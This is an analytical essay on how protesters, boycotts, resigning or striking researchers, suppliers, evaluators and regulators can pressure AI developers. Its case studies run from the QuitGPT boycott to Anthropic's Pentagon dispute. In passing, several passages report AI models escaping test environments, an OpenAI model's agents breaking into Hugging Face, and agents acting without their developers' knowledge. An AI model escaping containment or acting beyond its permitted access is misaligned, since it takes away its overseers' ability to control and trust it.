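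Refunded donations don't show that politicians voted differently, and a company can still lobby them in private. But *A Neglected Mechanism of Social Movement Political Influence* (2014) argues that protesters can change government policy by targeting the companies that oppose a reform, because this weakens the opposition. A campaign for an AI safety law might therefore succeed without winning any concessions from a developer, if the developer decided the law was no longer worth fighting.

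### The activist's dilemma

Since coverage matters so much, protesters are tempted to do something journalists can't ignore. In 2020 Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff reported six experiments on how the public reacts to such tactics. Participants read about protesters who used either moderate tactics or extreme ones, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property. Participants supported the movement less when its tactics were extreme, whether the cause was animal rights or opposition to abortion, and in five of the six experiments they also supported the cause itself less. They tended to see the extreme tactics as immoral and so felt they had less in common with the protesters.

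Feinberg and colleagues called this the activist's dilemma, because the tactics that attract attention and put pressure on institutions also tend to lose public support. The experiments measured reactions to a short description, and those reactions may fade. But voting records suggest the effect can be real. Omar Wasow found in 2020 that white Americans who lived near non-violent black-led protests in the 1960s voted more Democratic, while violence by protesters moved white voters towards the Republicans.

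The extreme wing of a movement, which researchers call its radical flank, may nevertheless help a moderate group. Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested this in 2022 with two experiments on 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group and another group in the same movement. They supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics, but radical aims did not have this effect. Radical tactics made the moderate group seem less radical by comparison, and participants identified with it more.

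There is some evidence of this outside the laboratory. In November 2022 supporters of the British climate group Just Stop Oil climbed gantries over the M25, London's orbital motorway, and stopped traffic on four days. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed about 1,400 people before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate organisation, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent. Support was more likely to have risen among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. The rise was small, and the protests may not explain all of it, because the annual UN climate conference took place in the same month. The surveys showed no clear change in support for climate policies.

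These results are compatible because they concern different groups. A group that blocks a road is likely to become less popular, but a separate, more moderate group with a similar aim may gain support. This requires the public to know the moderate group and be able to tell it from the radical one, so a movement with only one well-known organisation loses popularity without this benefit.

Popularity also matters less when a protest hurts the target directly. In a 1961 Gallup poll, 57 per cent of Americans thought that sit-ins and similar demonstrations would hurt black people's chances of integration in the South. Yet Biggs and Andrews found that the sit-ins worked. The shops lost trade whatever the rest of the country thought. A group that can't hurt its target directly has to rely on public opinion, so an unpopular tactic is riskier for it.

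### QuitGPT

The largest boycott of an AI developer so far began in late January 2026. Dozens of left-leaning teenagers and people in their twenties across the United States organised the QuitGPT campaign, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI users are cancelling their subscriptions after a co-founder's shocking donation*, which relays a report from MIT Technology Review. They objected that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports President Trump. They also objected that ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, used a tool built on an OpenAI model to screen job applicants.

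The organisers had taken the idea from a video by Scott Galloway, a marketing professor. His plan for influencing Trump was very indirect. If OpenAI lost subscribers, he argued, the stock market might fall, and the threat to the economy might persuade Trump to change course.

The campaign was well designed in some ways. It asked people to take one simple action against one company. Galloway listed many companies in his campaign, Resist and Unsubscribe, but recommended QuitGPT to anyone who wanted to do only one thing, arguing that the most effective boycotts had been "narrow and easy". King's data partly support this, since boycotts with several targets won fewer concessions. OpenAI was also large and famous, which attracts coverage. The actor Mark Ruffalo supported the boycott, according to Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral*. One Instagram post received more than 36 million views.

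But the campaign gave OpenAI little reason to concede. QuitGPT said on its website that it could "push OpenAI over the edge" and make an example of it, so that other chief executives would think twice before working with Trump. A company gains nothing by conceding if it expects the boycott to continue regardless. The campaign might still deter other companies, though that would be hard to observe.

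### How many people quit

The campaign's own figures grew quickly. By 12 February more than 17,000 people had signed up on its website. Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT* later reported that organisers claimed over 700,000 pledges to cancel paid subscriptions, a figure nobody had independently verified. In early March, The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* reported a claim of 2.5 million signatures. By June the campaign said four million people had "taken action".

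These figures don't all count the same thing. According to Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (2026), the four million came from website signatures, shares on social media and app usage data. That total could include someone who shared a post and kept using ChatGPT.

The revenue estimate for Resist and Unsubscribe has a similar problem. Galloway used page views to calculate $248 million a year in lost revenue for the companies on his list, assuming that 5 per cent of visitors cancelled something (Fortune, 2026). At 1 per cent, the figure would be about $50 million.

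Independent data show a sharp but brief reaction at the end of February, after OpenAI agreed to supply its models to the Pentagon. Anthropic had just refused a Pentagon contract that lacked firm limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives the market research firm Sensor Tower's estimates of app use over the following days.

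| ChatGPT app | Change |
|---|---|
| US uninstalls, Saturday 28 February | Up 295% on the day before |
| US downloads, Saturday 28 February | Down 13% on the day before |
| US daily users, Saturday 28 February | Down 13% on the day before |
| US daily users, compared with the previous week | Down 2% |
| Worldwide daily users, Monday 2 March | Up 3% on the day before |

The first figure made the headlines, but Lee gave no absolute number, and uninstalls can quadruple from a low level without many people leaving. Many people use ChatGPT for work or study, so the normal weekend dip probably explains some of the Saturday fall in users and some of the Monday rise. The weekly comparison avoids most of this problem and shows a small loss. US visits to ChatGPT's website fell further, by 17 per cent on the Sunday compared with the previous week.

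The effect was hard to see worldwide. ContentGrip's *ChatGPT uninstalls spike after OpenAI’s defense partnership sparks backlash* reported that the mobile app still had 250.5 million daily users. ChatGPT had grown from about 800 million weekly users in October 2025 to nearly 900 million in December, a gain of four million users about every three days.

The revenue at stake was also small. If 700,000 people had each cancelled a $20 monthly subscription, OpenAI would have lost $168 million a year. Its chief financial officer had put annual revenue at more than $20 billion at the end of 2025, so the loss would have been less than 1 per cent. Some of OpenAI's revenue also comes from businesses, which are unlikely to change supplier because of an Instagram post. Anthropic is even less exposed to a consumer boycott because it earns most of its revenue from business customers.

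### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI made a concession, but the boycott was only one of several pressures on it. It announced the Pentagon deal on Friday 27 February, and by the following Monday Sam Altman had asked the Pentagon to rework it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The new wording barred the intentional use of OpenAI's system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial brokers. The earlier version had mentioned only private information. Altman also said intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency could not use the service without a further change to the contract. The two sides had not signed the new wording when Axios reported it.

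*Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) describes the criticism Altman faced over a weekend about OpenAI's Pentagon deal. Many OpenAI employees had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, and one OpenAI researcher had said publicly that he did not think the deal was worth it. Outside critics accused OpenAI of undercutting Anthropic after it had taken a stand. Customers were leaving bad reviews and downloading Anthropic's Claude. Altman told staff that the company shouldn't have rushed the announcement, and that it had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

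One case isn't enough to separate these pressures, but the staff probably mattered more than the boycott. OpenAI depends heavily on researchers who could easily get jobs elsewhere, while the number of departing customers was small. The customers may also have helped through what King would call mediated disruption, by giving journalists a dramatic figure and the staff some evidence that the public agreed with them.

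The Pentagon also apparently felt it was conceding very little. One of its officials told Axios that the added language showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI said the wording significantly improved the terms on surveillance but noted that it did not address autonomous weapons. Other lawyers questioned whether anyone could enforce it. The deal still went ahead, and the new terms did not deal with QuitGPT's original complaints about the donations and ICE.

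FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* reports that QuitGPT supporters demonstrated outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters on 3 March, the day after the company agreed to the changes. In June the campaign issued a new statement after reports that OpenAI had confidentially filed for a share offering. The timing was sensible, because a company about to sell shares has more reason to worry about its image. Once the shares are trading, critics can also see how investors react, which they could not in February.

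The boycott may have affected Anthropic more than OpenAI. Claude reached first place in Apple's US App Store that weekend, and on 2 March it had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time. Claude's revenue from subscriptions bought in the app rose by 28 per cent on the Friday and 25 per cent on the Saturday. These gains started from a small base, since ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times larger, but they gave Anthropic some compensation for the government contract it had given up and so made it easier for the company to keep to its limits.

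Boycotting a single AI developer helps people who want developers to refuse certain work, but not people who want all developers to slow down, because a customer who moves from ChatGPT to Claude pays a different company to build the next model. Boycotting every developer would avoid this problem, but participants would have to give up much more, and the boycott would lose the advantage of a narrow target.

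A boycott of OpenAI is also less certain to affect politicians than the boycotts in McDonnell and Werner's data, because their theory depends on politicians being embarrassed by their connection to the company. A boycott by Trump's opponents over support for Trump is unlikely to make his administration distance itself from OpenAI, though it might make Democrats do so.

### Hunger strikes and protests at the offices

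Street protests against AI developers have been much smaller. In June 2025 about 60 people gathered outside Google DeepMind's London office with PauseAI, a group that wants to halt development of the most powerful models. They accused Google of breaking a promise by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without publishing full safety information at the same time. Two months later, 60 British parliamentarians made the same accusation in an open letter that PauseAI organised. Google said it was meeting its commitments. The protest had a precise complaint that legislators could repeat, which probably matters more than its size.

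In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco that lasted about 30 days. Michael Trazzi and Denys Sheremet did the same outside DeepMind for shorter periods. A hunger strike is extreme, but the protesters harm only themselves, so the public may not react to it as people did to blocked roads and vandalism in the experiments. A very small group can also attract journalists this way. The main weakness of a hunger strike is that it works only if the target cares, or depends on someone who does.

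Trazzi asked Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, to say publicly that the company would stop developing its most advanced models if the other major developers agreed to do the same. The demand was unusually well chosen, because it required little of DeepMind unless its rivals also stopped. Hassabis did not agree during the strike. In January 2026 an interviewer at Davos asked him whether he would support a pause if every other company and country paused, and he said he thought so. The strike may have helped to get people asking that question, but his answer did not commit DeepMind to anything, and the condition that every country join made it easier to give.

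Another American group, Stop AI, has blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, and police have arrested several of the group's members. Protesters at segregated lunch counters kept customers away, but OpenAI's customers reach its models over the internet, so a blocked entrance only inconveniences the company and perhaps loses it a few hours of work. Blockading a data centre would threaten something the company needs more, but it would also carry much heavier legal risks and would probably lose far more public support if it interrupted services that hospitals or other businesses use.

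These groups have so little direct leverage that they depend on what the public and politicians think of them. Most people have probably heard of neither Stop AI nor PauseAI, so they are more likely to confuse the two than to see PauseAI as moderate by comparison. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside after a reported threat from someone previously associated with Stop AI. The group said that he was no longer involved and that it remained committed to non-violence. Other protesters then had to explain that they had nothing to do with him, and a company that doesn't want to meet any of them can cite staff security as a reason.

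## Resigning, striking and refusing to cooperate

An AI developer relies heavily on its researchers and on some of the organisations it works with, so they can put pressure on it by withdrawing what they supply. It can wait for protesters outside its office to go home, because they supply nothing it needs.

People who resign take their work away for good and give up their place in meetings. If they only threaten to resign, managers who believe them can still avoid the loss by conceding. Strikers stop work together but expect to return, so they keep their influence inside the organisation. A person or firm can also refuse to lend a name or provide a service, as when a professor turns down a seat on an advisory board or a supplier forbids certain uses of its product. All four acts are more effective when the organisation would struggle to find a replacement.

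### How exit strengthens voice and drains it

Hirschman developed his theory after wondering why Nigeria's railways stayed so bad despite competition from lorries. The customers who minded most, and would have complained loudest, had switched to lorries, while public money covered the lost revenue. He saw a similar risk in state schools when the parents who care most about quality move their children to private ones. But he also thought that managers listen more to people who could leave, so a group needs members who have that option but haven't yet used it.

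Suppose a developer has dropped a safety test that would cost $8 million to restore. Three of the ten people on its safety team care enough to resign over it, and each departure would cost the developer $5 million in delays. Four others will object in meetings if at least three colleagues already do, and the last three never object. Managers see a 40 per cent chance that the three would carry out a threat to resign. Once one has left, managers see a 90 per cent chance that the other two will follow. Their replacements would not object in meetings.

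| Researchers who have left | Team members who object | Cost if the rest of the three leave | Expected cost | Does the developer restore the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | $15m | $6m | No |
| 1 | 2 | $10m | $9m | Yes |
| 2 | 1 | $5m | $4.5m | No |
| 3 | 0 | $0 | $0 | No |

The first resignation gets the test restored by making the other two threats to resign believable. If all three leave at once, the developer loses $15 million, and restoring the test would not recover any of it. Even the successful resignation reduces the number of people who object from seven to two, because one has left and the four who would only object alongside others have gone quiet. The team will therefore be weaker in the next dispute.

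OpenAI's safety staff shrank in a similar way in 2024. Its superalignment team worked on controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people, and OpenAI disbanded it within days of its two leaders leaving that May. In August, Kokotajlo told Fortune that about half of the roughly 30 people working on the long-term safety of advanced AI had left, though he was not a neutral source, having left himself.

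Departures do not always weaken protest by those who stay, though. For decades, East Germany's government had weakened its opposition by letting critics leave for the West or expelling them. In 1989 so many people left through Hungary that those who remained began to protest in the streets, some of them chanting that they were staying. Hirschman revisited his theory in a 1993 essay on these events and concluded that leaving ("exit") and speaking up ("voice") can reinforce each other. People left behind may learn from a very public departure that others share their view.

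Hirschman also noticed that people can't fully leave an organisation whose harm reaches everyone. A researcher who resigns over a dangerous model can still be harmed by it, unlike a customer who stops buying bad bread. This gives concerned people a reason to stay, and Hirschman worried that they would give it too much weight. Writing about officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War, he observed that a government can make a dissenter its official doubter, whose objections it expects and doesn't have to answer.

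### The staff threat at OpenAI in 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter in which they threatened to follow him to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to remove him, also signed. Late on 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board, which included only one of the directors who had dismissed him.

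The board had good reason to believe the threat. Microsoft had offered jobs to everyone, and it had the computers and a licence to OpenAI's technology, so staff could have resumed much of their work there. So many had signed that nobody would be leaving alone. Employees also stood to lose money if Altman didn't return, because OpenAI was about to let them sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead without him. The board could not replace 700 people and would have controlled very little if they left.

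Some of the signatories may have been bluffing. Business Insider later reported that few employees wanted to work for Microsoft and that some had felt pressure to sign. Even a bluff works if the other side believes it, and the board had only a few days to decide.

The result benefited the chief executive, who already had powerful allies. The directors had the legal authority to remove him, but the staff had more leverage. A law firm's review for OpenAI later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and not to concerns about product safety, so the outcome was not simply a defeat for safety. But any later board that wants to overrule management on safety has to consider how the same staff might respond.

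Employees who made the same threat to get slower releases would lack several of these advantages. No chief executive would be arranging jobs for them elsewhere, and a rival that hired them would probably be racing too. The staff in 2023 were protecting the value of their shares, but a demand for slower releases could reduce that value.

### What followed individual resignations

A single researcher is much easier to replace than a whole workforce. NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?* lists several researchers who left in protest between 2024 and 2026, and Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) adds David Robinson of OpenAI's Safety Systems team.

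| Who left | When | Complaint | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | May 2024 | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | OpenAI disbanded his team |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | February 2026 | Pressure to set aside what mattered most | No visible concession |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | September 2026 | A reckless race to build AI that improves itself | Worldwide coverage, support from colleagues, a promised bill |
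| David Robinson, OpenAI | September 2026 | "Unimpeded optimism" had made things dangerous | An article in The Atlantic, no visible concession |
| Sofia Liguori, Google DeepMind | October 2026 | Military contracts with the US and Israel | Coverage; the contracts continued |

Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and then for a few months at Anthropic, had the largest audience. He left two months before his Anthropic equity was due to vest. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026) says his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Senator Bernie Sanders promised legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) says that public attention to AI risk surged over the following days, and that calls for a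 slowdown from the developers' own chief executives added to that attention.

Support from colleagues who stayed may have mattered as much as the audience. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that key staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the researcher's warning, which had not happened after earlier resignations. Their agreement made it harder for managers to dismiss him as one unhappy employee who was leaving.

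It is harder to show that Coxon changed what a developer did. On 30 November Dario Amodei announced a delay to Anthropic's next model. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that the company will also try waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. The wait relates to Coxon's concern, but he wanted Anthropic to refuse altogether to build AI that improves itself. Amodei called the delay proactive and did not credit the staff. Any of several other events since the summer, including the escape of both companies' models from test environments, could have led to the same decision.

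Coxon himself was not satisfied. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he stood with protesters outside its headquarters and told AFP that only political action would slow the companies down (The Standard, *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants*, 2026). He still owned OpenAI shares, which he called "blood money" at Stanford University while admitting that he liked money. After people ridiculed him, he promised to give the shares' full value to AI safety organisations. Anyone planning a public resignation would probably do well to decide what to do with their shares first.

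The case of Liguori, a Google DeepMind engineer, shows the limits of one person refusing to work. According to Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, Liguori had joined to work on AI for routing power through the electrical grid. The day after Google announced its classified Pentagon contract in April, she stopped working, using sick leave and holiday, and in October she resigned in a letter urging colleagues to "stay human". The military contracts did not depend on her, so she had no direct leverage over them. She had more effect on the lifelong ban on criticism, which the company was looking to amend.

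### Stopping work together

A strike avoids the worst feature of resignation, which is that the organisation loses the people who care most. In November 2018 about 20,000 Google employees and contractors walked out over the company's handling of sexual harassment. A week later Google stopped requiring employees to take harassment claims to private arbitration, and it soon extended the change to other disputes. It did not grant the organisers' demand for an employee representative on the board, which would have given staff a say in many more decisions. Two of the organisers later said managers had retaliated against them, and both left in 2019.

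The walkout lasted only part of a day, so it did its damage mainly through publicity. A longer strike by AI researchers, like the one DeepMind's union organisers have proposed, would be unusual because revenue would hold up at first, while the existing models went on answering customers. Work on the next model would fall behind, however, and a developer could lose its narrow lead if the stoppage lasted several weeks.

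If safety researchers strike while everyone else works, the developer may release its next model on time with less testing. Their strike helps only if the release can't go ahead without their work. If the developer's published safety plan requires their tests, the developer would have to delay the release, hire outside testers or risk violating SB 53.

British law protects unions that call strikes only if the dispute is wholly or mainly about subjects such as pay, working conditions or the allocation of work. As in bargaining, a demand for the right to refuse projects fits that list better than a demand about Google's choice of customers.

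### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

Companies can also refuse to supply something, as Anthropic did with a far more powerful customer, the Pentagon. According to Anthropic's court petition, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy. That September it insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

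The Pentagon could manage without Anthropic, since seven other AI companies, including OpenAI and Google, signed agreements with the department. In March 2026 the Pentagon also labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws, which barred defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

Two courts have reached different results on the two laws:

- On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled against the government. Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, explains her distinction: the Pentagon may reject Anthropic's terms and choose another supplier, but it may not use other powers to punish the company for refusing and for criticising the government.
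- On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label under the other law, by two votes to one. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but held that the law concerns what a supplier does and not why.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s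 Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed three major rulings since 2018 that had favoured the government. The court had announced no decision by the end of November, so the Pentagon could still keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. The September ruling did not bar Claude from the rest of the federal government.

If the September ruling stands, every supplier will risk more by refusing. A company that builds limits into its product could lose business with other defence contractors as well as the contract in dispute. Anthropic itself argues that the majority turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach any contractor.

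The refusal may have influenced the terms of military AI work, though it did not stop that work. OpenAI says its contracts now rule out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These terms are close to the two limits that Anthropic had kept and made famous, which OpenAI's staff and critics could then compare with OpenAI's contract. The Pentagon perhaps found the wording easier to accept from a supplier it was not already in dispute with.

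An earlier refusal, at Google, had less lasting effect. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, argues that AI workers have changed their workplaces, and gives the example of the Google employees who pressed the company to withdraw from Project Maven in 2018. Reis also cites Haydn Belfield's view that a shared culture and the scarcity of AI talent have helped such campaigns. Google withdrew, but the Pentagon continued the project with other contractors, including Palantir, and Google later returned to military AI. A refusal by one supplier delays the work, and the delay is shorter when more suppliers can take it over.

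### Whether safety researchers should join or stay

People who think that AI could cause a catastrophe disagree about whether they should work for the companies building it.

Part of the case for joining is that staff can influence the company. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that staff say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state legislators. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, an independent auditing bill in California. Its president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives have to prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep their best researchers. OpenAI said that what it saw in its own technology drove its policy. Executives were also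 adapting to a political backlash, so staff pressure doesn't fully explain the change.

Insiders can also study models that nobody else can reach, and they learn about problems early. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, some of them wanted their companies to stop training new models, while others thought the problems could be fixed. If everyone with such worries had refused to join, these arguments would be happening outside the companies, among people who had not seen the models. Companies also usually fill vacancies, and the next candidate may care less about these problems.

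The first objection is that safety work can also make a product easier to sell, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did. Safety researchers helped to develop this method, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It made models more helpful and less offensive, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT, which set off much of the commercial race. Paul Christiano, one of the method's inventors, has argued, perhaps rightly, that others would soon have found something similar and that the research did more good than harm.

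Anthropic is an even larger example. Its founders left OpenAI and set up the company in 2021 with a promise of greater caution, and five years later it is one of the leaders in the AI race. Critics say the founders added a competitor to that race. Defenders answer that Anthropic's safety policy became a model for laws and other companies' policies. They also say the field would have been less careful without the company, though nobody can observe what would have happened in its absence.

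Staying can also change what an employee believes. Salary, shares and friendships make it more comfortable to believe that the company is doing the right thing, as Emerson's account of cost reduction would predict. Lotz mentions an Axios report that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity would safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Amodei disputed the reporting and rejected the idea. Even if the report is accurate, the employees may have held that view when they arrived, so the report is weak evidence that working there changed their minds.

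Whether it is better to resign or stay depends heavily on the job. Someone who makes models more capable adds directly to the danger they fear, so to justify staying, they have to believe that their influence outweighs this harm. Coxon was in this position, and by leaving he withdrew work he thought harmful. Someone who tests models for dangerous behaviour contributes less to the race to build more capable models, and more is lost if someone less careful replaces them. A tester who stays can do the most good at a company that acts on test results, and very little at one that ignores them.

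A researcher who joins can reduce the risk of gradual accommodation by writing down beforehand what would make them leave, such as a release despite a failed test or an order to hide a result from the board. Giving a copy to a friend outside the company helps, as does saving enough to live without the unvested shares. These preparations also make a later threat to leave more credible, so the researcher may never have to carry it out.

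### Automation and staff leverage

All this assumes that developers need their researchers. Anthropic said in *When AI Builds Itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's software in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In September it said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Both figures are Anthropic's own, and its models produced the ratings behind the second.

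The first figure is weaker evidence about leverage than it seems, because people still choose what to build, check the code and decide whether an experiment worked. These may be the hardest tasks to replace. The second figure is better evidence, but people supervise the work that Claude leads.

Other evidence from 2026 suggests that people remain necessary. In *Can AI Agents Conduct Open-Ended AI Research?*, Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated research intern, but more than half of the intern's successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security. Curi reports pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars for elite researchers, and companies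 would not pay this much if they could do without them.

The table shows how much a developer's output would fall if half its researchers went on strike, under two assumptions about supervision. It assumes that output depends only on the work people lead and the work AI leads. The 80 per cent row is hypothetical.

| Share of research led by AI | Fall if AI-led work continues in full | Fall if AI-led work needs the usual supervision |
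|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 26% | 37% | 50% |
| 80% | 10% | 50% |

At the level of automation Anthropic reports, a developer would still lose at least a third of its research in a strike. At 80 per cent, the loss would depend almost entirely on whether the remaining staff could each supervise more AI work. If they could not, each supervisor who stopped work would halt several people's worth of research, and the few who understood the systems best would have more leverage than any researcher has now. But a developer could win over ten such people with money and status more easily than it could a thousand.

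Staff who expect their leverage to fall have a reason to use it early, as some of DeepMind's organisers have concluded. They could ask for protections that last, such as a right to refuse work or an outside body with access to test results, because promises that depend on their ability to strike will weaken as they lose it. Amodei's proposed waiting periods would help them slightly, since a developer that can't yet use its newest model for research needs people more. Fewer researchers would also mean fewer people who could notice and report problems.

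### Evaluators who refuse inadequate access

Outside evaluators give a developer credibility, which they can withhold by refusing to test its models. Suppose a developer offers a testing organisation three days with a model and no access to its internal reasoning. If the organisation accepts, the developer can say that independent experts tested the model, but if it refuses, it learns nothing. Refusal harms the developer only if customers or officials notice that the test is missing and nobody else will do it on the same terms.

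People who resign or refuse to cooperate risk being replaced by someone laxer. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire their own pollution auditors, who often reported that a plant met the legal limit when it did not. An honest auditor could have refused a client, but the client would have hired someone else. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). For a randomly chosen group of factories, auditors were assigned at random, paid from a central fund and subject to checks on some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

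AI evaluators can make themselves harder to replace by agreeing on the minimum access any of them will accept and publishing it. This is a coalition in Emerson's sense, because the developer loses its alternatives. The agreement is easier to keep while only a few organisations can do the most demanding tests, but newcomers looking for their first client will be tempted to break it.

An evaluator can also accept poor access and say so prominently. After its model broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, work in its offices for six days. METR published what it found and called the investigation brief. The public learned more than it would have if METR had refused, although a reader who sees only the headline may mistake the visit for a full inspection.

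Evaluators also depend on a developer's employees to tell them what to ask for, and that contact can be risky for the employees. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for mishandling sensitive information, including in work with an outside evaluation organisation. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) reports that all three had recently posted about AI safety. KBC's *OpenAI fires workers for mishandling ‘sensitive information’* relays the BBC's understanding that they were not fired for raising safety concerns. Outsiders can't check either account, but other employees will probably be more careful about talking to evaluators. An access agreement that names the documents and staff an evaluator may consult would protect both sides.

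People who lend an organisation only their names have less to withhold, but they are hard to replace in public. In March 2019 Google announced an outside council to advise it on AI ethics. One member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, declined to serve, and more than 2,000 employees objected to another, the president of a conservative think tank. Google abolished the council about a week after announcing it, without replacing it. The case showed how quickly a company will drop a body that no longer improves its reputation.

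## How regulators influence firms with more money and knowledge

A company can't close a regulator the way it can close its own ethics council, but even a regulator with strong legal powers often has to ask a developer what happened. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, said in November that companies had reported incidents in which AI agents escaped from tests. The European Commission still had no overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. Virkkunen added that developers sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

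A regulator also needs staff who understand the answers a company gives, and access to models that only the company can use. Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July ran on a research model that OpenAI had never released (Narayan, 2026, *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*). A regulator that examined only the models on sale would have missed it.

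A lack of money puts regulators at a further disadvantage. New York has budgeted $10.4 million to implement its new AI safety law (Finance.ua, *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*), which is less than some developers pay a single elite researcher.

### Persuasion first, with sanctions behind it

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite asked how a regulator with few staff could get large firms to obey. If it punishes every breach, it runs out of money and antagonises managers who meant to comply. If it only ever persuades, cynical managers ignore it. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed that it start with persuasion, escalate only when a firm won't cooperate, and ease off when the firm does. They drew the sanctions as a pyramid, because the regulator should use the lowest ones most:

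1. Persuade the firm to fix the problem.
2. Send a formal warning.
3. Impose a civil penalty.
4. Prosecute.
5. Suspend the firm's licence.
6. Revoke the licence.

Suppose a developer has skipped a test that the law requires. An official asks for the test at a meeting, and if the developer runs it, the matter ends there with little effort or expense for anyone. If the developer stalls, the official sends a warning with a deadline, then seeks a fine if the developer misses it. The developer is more likely to agree at the first meeting because its managers know that a fine could follow.

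Moderate sanctions matter as much as the most severe one, because a regulator that can only punish a firm by closing it will hardly ever do so, and the firm knows this.

Escalation also takes time, and an AI developer could finish training a dangerous model while officials were still waiting for a reply to their warning. Robert Baldwin and Julia Black pointed out in 2008 that a regulator may have to begin near the top of the pyramid when a risk could be catastrophic.

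Ayres and Braithwaite also suggested letting firms write their own rules, which the regulator would approve and then enforce. California's SB 53 works somewhat like this. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that the law lets developers design their own safety practices and government bodies check their claims. But the state does not have to approve a developer's plan, so it can find itself enforcing a weak one.

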